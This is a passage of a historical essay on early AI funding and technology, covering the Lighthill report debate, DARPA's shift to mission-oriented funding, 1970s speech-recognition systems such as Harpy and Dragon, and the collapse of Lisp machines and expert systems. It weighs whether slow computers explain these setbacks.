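The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, of the University of Sussex, wrote the longest reply in the published symposium. He thought the letter B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful or existed in any brain. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument, and that AI researchers had known about it for years, which was why they worked on heuristics. Nobody could yet tell how well heuristics would work with large stores of knowledge, and he thought Lighthill's pessimism on this was close to an act of faith.

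McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, agreed that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, though he conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. His main complaint was that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's central task of studying the structure of information and of problem solving independently of any application or animal. Lighthill had treated the need to give programs detailed knowledge as a sign of failure, but McCarthy considered it a research problem about how to represent knowledge in a computer.

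McCarthy wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," but he still judged AI to have been "only moderately successful". He thought too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked. He also said that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions that failed because the schemes were wrong. He did not list slow computers among the field's faults, which fits his lifelong view that a lack of ideas was holding AI back.

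Not everyone in the symposium defended the field. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. He thought it would be disastrous either to stop supporting all work under that label or to give that work privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology. He thought its value lay in using computer programs to express and test precise theories of human thought, and he suggested calling that work "cognitive science".

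Of those who replied, Michie was the angriest about Lighthill's procedure. Lighthill had listed the leading Americans among his sources, but Michie pointed out that Lighthill had only read their papers and had not asked for their opinions, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot. He argued that robots were test equipment, and that calling the whole field "building robots" was like naming aerodynamics after the wind tunnel.

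Sutherland and Michie both asked for PDP-10s, mainly because of the software. American laboratories had written the field's languages and programs for the PDP-10, and British researchers could not run them on British computers. Sutherland wrote that no British group was likely to get far without access to a PDP-10. Michie wrote that his primary consideration was access to this growing stock of programs, not the machine's design. A faster British machine would not have solved this problem, so the requests are poor evidence that British AI was failing because its computers were too slow.

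### Was the report aimed at Edinburgh?

Haigh states in *Communications of the ACM* that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar writes more cautiously that the council gave "a preliminary steer" to an apparently independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it quite a strong steer and adds that the council seems to have worried about costs.

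Michie's laboratory had enemies. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who wrote that its concentration of talent, its publicity and its emphasis on research over teaching annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. Agar also found a 1982 letter in which Lighthill wrote that the atmosphere his report created had allowed the university to reorganise so that its main AI work went on very satisfactorily "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter shows that Lighthill approved of what happened to Michie, but not that he or the council had planned it in 1971. Haigh's version is therefore plausible but goes beyond this evidence.

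Agar's own explanation focuses more on Lighthill than on Edinburgh. Lighthill, who had earlier directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. This belief shaped his argument, in which automation was accountable to industry and brain modelling to biology, but category B was accountable to nobody outside AI. Agar finds the classification ironic because Michie had drawn almost the same picture in a mid-1960s report to the council, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a connecting bridge marked with a question mark.

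Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and ten other American researchers also objected in a letter to Flowers in May 1973, and Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on BBC television that year. Even so, according to the introduction to a later edition of the Lighthill Report, British academics and the council itself suffered "a massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade. Research continued at Edinburgh and elsewhere, but no one attempted another major programme until September 1982. That year, Needham and a colleague reviewed British AI for the council and recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

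None of the motives historians have proposed for the British cuts is a judgement about the speed of computers. The price of computers may have mattered, since a council worried about costs had received a request for an expensive American machine.

### Why American funders changed course

Congress restricted the Defense Department's research money before Lighthill wrote his report. The Mansfield Amendment limited the department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" use in specific military functions. Accounts differ on its date, but 1969 is correct. The National Research Council traces the amendment to Public Law 91-121, the defence authorisation act for 1970, and dates its passage to 19 November 1969. Haigh gives 1973 and links the amendment to ARPA's renaming as DARPA, but he does not identify the statute, and Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, dates the renaming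 to 1972. The confusion is understandable, because the amendment took several years to affect AI.

The amendment covered military research in every science. Its supporters were reacting to the Vietnam War and the armed forces' influence over universities, not to AI's results or its computers.

Lawrence Roberts, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1969, added to the pressure by setting up a formal AI programme with its own budget line, which attracted more scrutiny from the Pentagon and Congress. According to the National Research Council, researchers had to supply more interim reports, and Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military.

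Lighthill's report prompted the Defense Department to appoint a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included several major AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its work informed George Heilmeier, then a senior defence research official and later director of DARPA. The agency moved money out of robotics and towards research with a defined military mission.

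Historians disagree about how much Lighthill contributed to this. Fleck thought the report had sharpened the focus of AI research considerably, but Saul Amarel, an American computer scientist, said that "it didn't affect this country". The Mansfield Amendment already gave Heilmeier a reason to demand military relevance, so the shift might well have happened without Lighthill. Skinner credits Heilmeier with mediating effectively between the Pentagon and the laboratories, a kinder view than researchers of the time often took.

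SRI suffered most, because it had committed itself heavily to robotics. Its robot Shakey, a wheeled machine with a television camera, could take a typed instruction, such as to push a block off a platform, then work out a plan and carry it out. DARPA withdrew its funding in 1974 or 1975. The best evidence about the reasons in Skinner's history comes from a 1989 interview with Nilsson, who worked on the project. He recalled that some officials thought battlefield robots were too far off, perhaps not coming until 2030, while the military had problems to solve in the 1970s. Others seemed to find robots too frightening to explain to Congress. DARPA wanted software to help commanders make decisions.

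Nilsson's group kept much of the research going by dropping the robot. Its new program used much of Shakey's planning software to tell an apprentice technician what to do next when repairing a piece of equipment, with the technician doing the physical work. This suggests that DARPA had objected to the lack of an immediate use, since it accepted a more immediately useful program that needed roughly the same kind of reasoning and ran on the same generation of computers.

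Nilsson does not mention slow computers as a reason the official thought robots were fifty years away, though they may have been one. Hardware was also not among the reasons for the amendment or part of Heilmeier's demand for relevance. The dispute before DARPA's speech programme ended in 1976 was about whether it had met its targets.

Even Moravec, who blamed slow machines for much of AI's slow progress, gave a different reason for the cuts. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes him recalling that researchers had promised DARPA far too much and delivered much less. They felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more. DARPA eventually felt duped, he said, and cut some contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Both explanations could be true, since slow machines could be why the results fell short. But better hardware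 would have protected these researchers only if it had improved their results faster than they raised their promises.

### Was there a general downturn?

These episodes amounted to a winter in Britain and at some American laboratories, but Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM argues that the field as a whole did not have one. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years. Its membership grew by about 23% a year over those five years, slightly faster than before the Lighthill report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by then one member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

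Other signs point the same way. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, as the subject was entering the computer science curriculum. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English books through the 1970s. Its use stalled only in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age.

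Haigh attributes the mismatch to who wrote the history. DARPA's large, informal contracts had gone to only a few institutions, and most people in the field had never received its funding. But the staff and graduates of those few institutions gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group built DENDRAL, remembered the cuts as the "end of Eden", according to Garvey.

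This is a strong argument against a collapse of interest, but a field can attract students while losing funding. Joining SIGART cost little, and Haigh's figures do not show how many members had research grants or how large the grants were. Haigh presents the membership count as a first step and suggests enrolments, conference attendance and publications as further measures, but these would also track the size of the community more closely than its budget.

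The National Research Council reports that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Moravec's account could still be right, because individual contracts can be lost while the total stays steady, and the Council's statement doesn't cover SRI, where the shift away from robotics did the most harm. The statement also comes from the Council's account of Roberts's time as head of DARPA's computing office, which began in 1969, and includes no annual figures, so it may not cover the whole period up to 1980. American consumer prices rose by more than 80% between 1973 and 1980, so a laboratory whose budget stayed level in dollars could buy only a little over half as much by the end.

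The first AI winter was therefore probably real but narrow. British support fell, American robotics lost its main funder, and the leading laboratories worked under tighter conditions, but the number of people interested in AI nearly tripled. A general shortage of computing power is an odd explanation for this pattern, because it should have held back researchers everywhere, most severely in the many places with worse computers than MIT or Stanford.

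Expensive computers may still have made the field easier to cut. Haigh argues that AI was so exposed to the decisions of a few government agencies partly because it relied on large, costly machines, was concentrated in a handful of laboratories and lacked commercial products. Falling prices would have reduced that dependence over the decade by letting more universities afford machines that could run AI programs. Some of the benefit of Moore's law in the 1970s may therefore have been that more people could work on AI, even though each had little more computing power than a researcher ten years earlier.

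## Speech understanding, 1971–1997

The theory that AI lacked computing power fits DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s better than it fits most early AI. The programme's best system worked within tight limits but took a minute or more to process a short sentence. Dictation software that could keep up with a speaker went on sale in 1997 and ran on computers about 100 times as fast.

### What DARPA asked for

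Lawrence Roberts launched the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, while he ran DARPA's computing office. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. According to the National Research Council, Roberts recalled the committee's chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, saying that it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon and J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of the same office, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year programme after that.

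The goals were unusually precise for AI. By 1976 a system was to accept connected speech, meaning speech without pauses between words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives the speed target as "a few times real-time" on a 100 MIPS computer, or about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Reddy led the Carnegie Mellon group, whose PDP-10s ran at about 1 MIPS. A program that only just met the target would have taken five minutes on one of these machines to process each second of speech. The planners had therefore allowed for computers much faster than the ones their contractors used.

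### The systems

DARPA gave its main contracts to Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). Carnegie Mellon built several systems in succession and treated the early ones as disposable. Reddy's figures for them are:

| System | First shown | Instructions per second of speech | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
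| Hearsay-I | June 1972 | 3–15 million | 69% of sentences not word-perfect |
| Dragon | April 1974 | 14–50 million | 51% of sentences not word-perfect |
| Harpy | September 1976 | 28 million | 5% of sentences misunderstood |
| Hearsay-II | 1976 | 2 to 20 times Harpy's | 16% of sentences misunderstood |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two systems ran on a range of smaller tasks and the last two on a vocabulary of 1,011 words. But the table lists computing in instructions, so a faster computer would not have changed any of the figures. Harpy handled a much larger vocabulary than Dragon with far fewer errors and a similar amount of computing because its methods were better.

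James Baker developed Dragon as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998) recounts that he and his wife, Janet, had moved there from Rockefeller University in New York partly because Rockefeller lacked the computing power to try out his ideas. Most AI researchers thought a computer could recognise a sentence only if it knew the grammar, the subject and something about the speaker's intentions. Baker instead used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of states that nobody can observe directly. A state might be a particular sound in a particular word. Each state has a probability of leading to each possible next state, and a probability of producing each kind of sound. The program looks for the chain of states that best explains the recording.

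### How Harpy worked

Harpy's builders, Bruce Lowerre and Reddy, combined features of Dragon and Hearsay-I. Its task was to answer spoken questions about a collection of documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" It did most of its work before anybody spoke:

1. A program turned the grammar into a network of words in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a smaller network of the ways people pronounce it.
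3. It adjusted the joins, because people run neighbouring words together. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that applying these rules in advance avoided repeating them during recognition.

The finished network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a short sound, and took a PDP-10 13 hours to build.

When someone spoke, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and worked through them in order. It compared each segment with the nodes that could come next and added the result to a running score for each route. If two routes met at the same node, it kept the better one. It also dropped every route whose score fell too far below the best, a technique now called beam search. Harpy kept more routes when the sound was ambiguous, which slowed the search.

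Representing the permitted sentences as a network largely avoids the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had blamed for the field's poor results in speech. If any of 1,011 words could follow any other, there would be about 10²¹ possible seven-word sentences. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point, which still leaves roughly 40 billion. But those sentences share most of their parts, and a network stores each shared part once. In *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Baker (1975) reports that Dragon's recognition time was the length of the utterance multiplied by (20.9 + 0.067 × the size of the network), so doubling the size of the network at most doubled the time needed to recognize a given utterance.

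Dragon, however, searched its whole network. For a network of 15,000 nodes, Baker's formula gives a processing time of about 1,000 times the length of the spoken sentence. Harpy's beam search examined only about 3% of its nodes, which would reduce the multiple to about 50 if the nodes of the two programs are comparable. By this estimate, beam search increased speed about as much as eight or nine years of hardware progress would, if hardware speed doubled every two years.

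Harpy needed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, less than a tenth of what the planners had allowed. On a 1 MIPS computer, a three-second sentence took nearly a minute and a half. The wait could have ranged from one minute to almost five, depending on the model of PDP-10 and whose rating of its speed is right. Harpy also used about 1.2 megabytes of memory and cost $5 a sentence by Reddy's figures.

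The system was severely limited. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, point out that the training and test recordings came from the same five speakers and that the system allowed only a narrow set of sentences. Each speaker first had to read about 20 training sentences. When Reddy's group tested a version designed to work for any speaker, using strings of spoken digits, the error rate rose from 2% to 7%, and to 11% over the telephone.

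### Why DARPA stopped

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without paying for the second five years. By then it was asking all its AI researchers for work with military uses. The immediate dispute was over whether the programme had succeeded. Reddy considered it a rare case of a five-year AI prediction coming true on time and within budget. Some researchers and DARPA managers thought it had failed. According to the National Research Council, they could disagree because nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start.

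The results were hard to compare. Harpy misunderstood 5% of its test sentences, BBN's system 56% and SDC's 76%, but the BBN and SDC grammars were much looser. BBN's allowed an average of 196 words at each point in a sentence, compared with Harpy's 33, which makes about 260,000 times as many seven-word sentences possible. The 1971 goals specified "a highly artificial syntax", so Harpy's narrow grammar was allowed. A manager hoping for something soldiers could use might still have felt that a system which understood only a small set of prearranged questions had met the goals only technically.

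Licklider later explained that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". He remembered a widespread feeling that speech understanding was "a bit ahead of its time". Slow computers may well have contributed, since a system that takes over a minute to answer makes a poor demonstration. But Harpy beat its speed target by a wider margin than any other goal, so DARPA could not fairly have cited speed as the reason for stopping.

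Other sponsors kept paying for speech research. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) reports that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice technology a year after DARPA withdrew, and that total government and industry funding was rising. Funding was shifting from basic research towards engineering. Companies were selling devices for specific markets, and these devices often recognised single words, which needed less computing than connected speech.

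### An hour for one sentence

The Bakers finished their doctorates in 1975 and joined IBM's research laboratory outside New York, where Frederick Jelinek was also leading work on statistical methods. At IBM they wrote a program that recognised continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. The program took about an hour to decode one sentence on an IBM System/370 mainframe.

If the sentence lasted three seconds, the program was 3,600 / 3 = 1,200 times too slow. A 1,200-fold improvement takes just over ten doublings, or about 20 years if speed doubles every two years and 15 years if it doubles every 18 months. Counting from 1977, two years before the Bakers left IBM in 1979, the program would run in real time sometime between 1992 and 1997.

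Dragon Systems, which the Bakers founded in 1982, released NaturallySpeaking in June 1997. It was the first general-purpose program for dictating continuous speech to a personal computer. The close match between its release date and the calculated date is partly luck. The calculation gives the date when a computer at the price of a System/370 could have run the program in real time. NaturallySpeaking ran on a personal computer that cost less than $2,000 by 1998, and a mainframe cost hundreds of times as much.

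Comparing the speeds of the machines avoids this problem. The larger System/370s of the mid-1970s ran at roughly 1 to 3 MIPS. An hour on one of them is 3.6 to 11 billion instructions, or 1,200 to 3,600 million per second of speech. That is 40 to 130 times what Harpy used, probably because IBM relied much less on a restrictive grammar. Moravec puts the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS, so they were still 12 to 36 times too slow to run the IBM program in real time. Even if their speed doubled every year, they would not have been fast enough until about 2001 or 2002.

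Faster machines supplied between five and seven of the ten doublings, so more efficient programs must have supplied the other three to five. This is a rough estimate, because neither the model of System/370 nor the exact length of the sentence is on record. It probably understates the contribution of software, because NaturallySpeaking's vocabulary, which the National Research Council puts at 23,000 words and MIT Technology Review at 230,000, was far larger than the IBM program's.

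Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) support this reading in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. They attribute Dragon Systems' success to simplifying existing algorithms to get the most out of the desktop computers of the day, rather than to radically new algorithms with lower error rates. James Baker is describing his own company, but founders don't usually play down their inventions, which makes the account more credible.

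### What else improved

NaturallySpeaking partly fits the strong form of the compute-starvation account, under which an old program should succeed once it runs on a new machine, and few other cases in AI come as close. It descended from James Baker's 1975 thesis, the same two people built it, and they named the company after his first system.

But a good deal had changed in the meantime. Huang and colleagues list what nobody knew how to do in 1976, and much of the list is about methods:

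- how to model each sound in the context of its neighbours
- how to estimate the probability of word sequences that rarely or never occur in the training data
- how to adapt to a new speaker
- how to search large vocabularies efficiently

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx in 1987. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* describes it as the first system to accurately recognise continuous, large-vocabulary speech from any speaker. Harpy had needed to be tuned to each voice.

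Huang and colleagues consider the statistical approach, supported by computing and large amounts of training data, the most significant driving force in the field's progress. The three are hard to separate because a statistical model needs many hours of recorded speech to estimate its probabilities, and processing those recordings takes fast computers with plenty of storage. But public bodies had to collect, label and distribute the recordings, which better chips alone did not supply. Huang and colleagues were also judging the years up to 2014, when companies had thousands of hours of speech, so data probably mattered less in 1997 than it did later.

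Agreeing on tests also helped. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, it settled the evaluation methods with its researchers in advance because of the earlier dispute. Each year, every group tested its system on the same material as the others. The National Research Council credits this with the rapid spread of the most successful techniques, but adds that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried. The tests did not require 1990s hardware, and DARPA could have introduced them in 1971.

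In 1977 Reddy attributed the slow progress to the number of ways to design a system. He counted 10 to 15 major decisions, each with three to ten reasonable options, and estimated that they allowed between a million and 100 million designs. The choices affected one another, so researchers could judge them only by building complete systems. He even thought that Hearsay-I, the 1972 system, could have met DARPA's goals if its builders had known what the group had since learned about the sounds of speech. This is evidence against the strong form, though faster computers would have made each trial quicker. Harpy benefited from easier trials, since its test runs needed less computing than Hearsay-II's and its builders could therefore debug and tune it more thoroughly.

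The timing of the two releases is better evidence that hardware mattered. IBM released its own continuous dictation program, ViaVoice, in August 1997, two months after Dragon's, and one industry analyst judged the two about equally accurate. Releases so close together suggest that something both companies relied on had become good enough, and the speed of personal computers is the obvious candidate. But both companies also used methods that had been public for years, and IBM had rushed its product out after hearing about Dragon's.

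The task was still not fully finished in 1997. Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (2007) reports that the first NaturallySpeaking needed about 45 minutes of training and got only about 75% of words right. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reviewer was impressed by that version but noted a fair number of mistakes, and thought the product "ready for prime time" only at version 3.0, in autumn 1998.

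### Did anyone propose waiting?

Some people in the 1970s expected hardware to solve part of the problem. In 1976 Reddy predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years. A new PDP-10 had cost about half a million dollars, 25 times as much. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the price of the same power falls 25-fold in a little over nine years. Hardware progress could therefore have brought the price of running Harpy down to $20,000 roughly on schedule, but Harpy would still have taken over a minute to process each sentence. Huang and colleagues concede that the goal took longer than Reddy had projected, although the eventual systems cost much less.

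Reddy's group was dividing Harpy's work among the processors of an experimental computer called C.mmp instead of waiting for faster chips, and by late 1977 one version ran faster than real time on several tasks. Another system, Locust, kept the network on disk so that a PDP-11 minicomputer could match the speed of Harpy on an older PDP-10. A laboratory with unusual hardware could therefore recognize limited speech in real time in the 1970s, but an affordable product was not possible.

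IBM's managers came closer to arguing for waiting. The Bakers wanted to give simpler systems to real users, but IBM told them this was premature, and they left in 1979. Their own company sold software that existing computers could run, including a 1990 dictation program with a 30,000-word vocabulary that required a pause after every word. The pauses made the task easier for the computer, which allowed the company to sell dictation software seven years before NaturallySpeaking.

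The Bakers eventually planned around hardware. In late 1993 they calculated from the growth in speed and memory that the best desktop computers could handle continuous speech within a few years. They sold a quarter of the company to the disk-drive maker Seagate and used the money to hire what became the largest speech research team in the world. In the autumn of 1995, pundits were still saying that such software would not arrive before 2000. The Bakers could forecast better because they already had a working method and knew how much computing it needed. DARPA's planners had no such method in 1971 and could only guess how much computing one would need. Their guess of 300 million instructions per second of speech was ten times too high for Harpy and several times too low for the program at IBM.

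## Lisp machines and expert systems, 1980–1993

The growing speed of ordinary computers, which let the Bakers sell dictation software, also helped put the makers of Lisp machines out of business. Customers spent about $200 million on Lisp machines in 1986, but by 1993 most of the manufacturers had gone bankrupt or dropped the product. Companies that sold expert systems also struggled, even though their programs could by then run on much cheaper computers.

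### What a Lisp machine did in hardware

Lisp programs store most things, including their own instructions, as lists. A list is a chain of cells, each holding the address of an item and the address of the next cell. The PDP-10 fitted a cell into one 36-bit word, which left 18 bits for each address, as Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc*. Eighteen bits can distinguish 2^18 = 262,144 locations. Even on a machine with more memory, a Lisp program could therefore use only about 1.2 megabytes, less than large expert systems needed.

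Lisp also postpones much of the work that other languages do before a program runs. A Fortran programmer declares that a variable will hold, say, a whole number. In Lisp the same variable may hold a number, some text or a list, so an ordinary computer has to run extra instructions to check the types before adding two values. Lisp machines reserved a few bits of every word for a tag giving the type of data, and their circuits checked the tags while doing the addition. They also had special instructions for garbage collection, which finds memory a program has stopped using and makes it available again. Their code was also more compact. A short factorial program took up 576 bits on a PDP-10 and 160 on MIT's Lisp machine.

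The other attraction was having a computer to oneself. Dan Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, recalls fifteen researchers at MIT sharing one machine with 2 megabytes of memory. Weinreb co-founded Symbolics, one of two companies set up in 1980 to sell MIT's design. The other company, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. By 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world, including those from Texas Instruments and Xerox.

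### How workstations overtook it

In 1988 a machine in Symbolics's main series cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while Sun workstations started at $14,000. Graylin and colleagues judge that Suns by then ran Lisp well enough for developing programs, which they had not done before the mid-1980s.

Sun bought its processors from companies like Motorola, which could spread the cost of designing a chip over far more customers than Symbolics would ever have. Sun also benefited from improvements in Lisp compilers, the programs that translate Lisp into a machine's own instructions. Weinreb describes the results on conventional hardware as "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes".

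The standard tests of Lisp speed came from a Stanford study of 1981–84, which Gabriel, in *Performance and Evaluation of LISP Systems*, reports. In December 1987 the company that had bought LMI's remains compared several machines on them in a confidential table, GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*. These are some of its results, in seconds, using the faster of two versions of the Symbolics 3600:

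| Test | Symbolics 3600 | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAK (calling functions) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Boyer (proving a theorem) | 9.40 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| Browse (searching a small database) | 21.43 | 22.1 | 5.09 |
| Triangle (solving a board puzzle) | 116.99 | 71.83 | 28.14 |
| FFT (arithmetic with decimals) | 3.87 | 69.46 | – |

On the first four tests, the Sun 4 was about three to five times as fast as the Symbolics machine. But the programmers had helped the Suns by declaring every data type in advance, which removed most of the checks that a Lisp machine does in hardware. GigaMos Systems expected that, without the declarations, the Suns would take some multiple of the time that Texas Instruments' newest Lisp machine needed. If the multiple was two, they would have been about as fast as the slower version of the 3600. GigaMos was developing its own Lisp machine and may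 have wanted to believe this, but even at equal speed a Sun would have been a bargain.

In a comment quoted by the blog lemonodor (2007), the programmer Paul Graham writes that Lisp ran as fast on a Sun workstation as on a Symbolics machine. He adds that speed alone did not make him switch, and complains that Lisp machines were needlessly baroque.

Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, a factor of 3.5. At Moravec's doubling time for the 1980s, the price of a given amount of ordinary computing fell 16-fold over the same period. To keep pace, Symbolics would also have had to make its machines four to five times faster. By 1999 a general-purpose computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about its original speed.

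Lisp machines had problems besides price. Xerox sold one for $9,995 in 1985, less than the cheapest Sun of 1988, but still abandoned the business. A Sun could also run the growing stock of Unix software, and a company could spread its cost over several uses. Weinreb could name only one firm, the design-software company ICAD, that built a product to run solely on Symbolics machines.

### What happened to the two companies

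LMI never sold many machines. It had shipped 23 by the end of 1983, and by 1986 it had 13% of the market to Symbolics's 58%. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987, having made no profit since 1980. It had been losing customers to Symbolics since 1985, so cheap workstations probably bankrupted a company that was already failing.

Symbolics is a better test, because it was the market leader. Its revenues, in millions of dollars, were:

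| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years. The company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993, two years after Texas Instruments had discontinued its own Lisp machines.

Symbolics also made many mistakes. It designed its own monitors, delivered new models one or two years late and signed ten-year leases on offices it did not end up needing. Weinreb adds that DARPA, whose grants had paid for many Symbolics customers' machines, cut its funding in the late 1980s. Tom Knight, who designed the original machine at MIT and co-founded the company, told Phillips that Symbolics would probably have struggled even with better management, given the competition from Sun and the decline in government money.

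Investors lost money in the collapse and AI lost some of its reputation, but researchers could now run Lisp for much less money. If slow, expensive machines had been the main thing holding AI back, companies selling AI software should have done well after 1987.

### How an expert system works

The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, originally called R1, which checked orders for Digital Equipment's VAX computers. A typical VAX had about 90 components, and customers often ordered incompatible parts or left out necessary ones. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand, which caused delays, and Digital had failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon then wrote XCON, which used rules instead.

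An expert system keeps its rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applies them. A much simplified rule might be that if an order includes a disk drive and no controller has room for it, the program should add a controller. XCON used forward chaining, which meant it started with the facts of an order and looked for rules whose conditions matched them. Applying a rule changed the facts, which could make other rules match, and the program continued until the configuration was complete. Diagnostic programs often use backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looks for evidence to support it.

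Because the rules were separate, a company could sell the engine without them. Such an engine was called a shell. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford made the first well-known one by removing the medical rules from Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections. The customer had to supply the knowledge. A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed the customer's experts, wrote draft rules, and ran them on test cases. The engineer then traced each mistake to the rules that caused it and went back to the experts.

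XCON did not need an especially fast computer. McDermott (1981) explains in *R1* that XCON had enough knowledge to recognise what to do at each step, so it "requires little search". This detailed knowledge prevented a combinatorial explosion, although Lighthill had regarded DENDRAL's need for such knowledge as a setback for AI.

According to the teaching notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to save $25 million a year. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, cites Digital's claim of more than $40 million, which includes savings from a related system.

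### The cost of keeping the rules up to date

XCON's first release had 480 rules according to Haigh, but *R1 And Beyond*, by Digital employee Stephen Polit, puts the number at about 750. Haigh and Polit may have counted different versions. XCON had 2,500 rules by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 60 a week.

Digital kept introducing products, and each one needed new rules in XCON. The rules affected one another, because any rule that changes the facts can trigger or block others. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 115,000 for 480 rules and 19 million for 6,200. The rules in most pairs don't interact, but whoever adds a rule has to find the existing rules it does interact with. Digital eventually designed a new rule language to make maintenance easier and began rewriting XCON in it.

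Polit thought maintenance, including adding new knowledge, was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the Digital engineers who first took over XCON were not AI experts, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage it themselves. Digital later gave its trainees a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, and by 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems.

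Digital could afford them. Even at $150,000 each per year, which is probably too high for 1989, they would have cost just under $9 million in total, well below the lower estimate of XCON's savings. A smaller company might need nearly as many people per rule and save far less, because it had fewer orders to check. Customers had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but they needed other specialists, who were also scarce, to run it. Haigh concludes that most customers struggled to build up the necessary skills.

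Getting knowledge out of people and into rules was slow and expensive, and AI researchers called this work the knowledge bottleneck. Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could do well on cases their rules covered and fail badly on cases just outside them. A program with rules only about blood infections would keep asking about them even if the patient had a broken leg, because it had none of the general knowledge that lets a blood infection specialist notice the injury.

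The most ambitious attempt to fix brittleness was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s to record the everyday knowledge people take for granted. Lenat expected the first stage to take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules and its owner still licenses it, but Haigh reports that the grand vision never materialised. Computers became vastly faster over those decades, so slow hardware is not a convincing explanation for that failure.

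### Would more computing have helped?

Better hardware made expert systems cheaper to run, and by the late 1980s customers could choose ones that ran on ordinary workstations and personal computers. According to Phillips, Neuron Data, which had used standard programming languages from the start, did better than rivals that were slow to move away from Lisp. But customers still had to obtain the rules. Often they also had to connect the program to existing databases, which for a Lisp program meant finding a Lisp programmer, and these were rare and expensive. Phillips found that companies put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into use. In 1986 analysts were predicting AI sales of $2 billion to $12 billion for 1990, but the industry's actual revenues were around $400 million.

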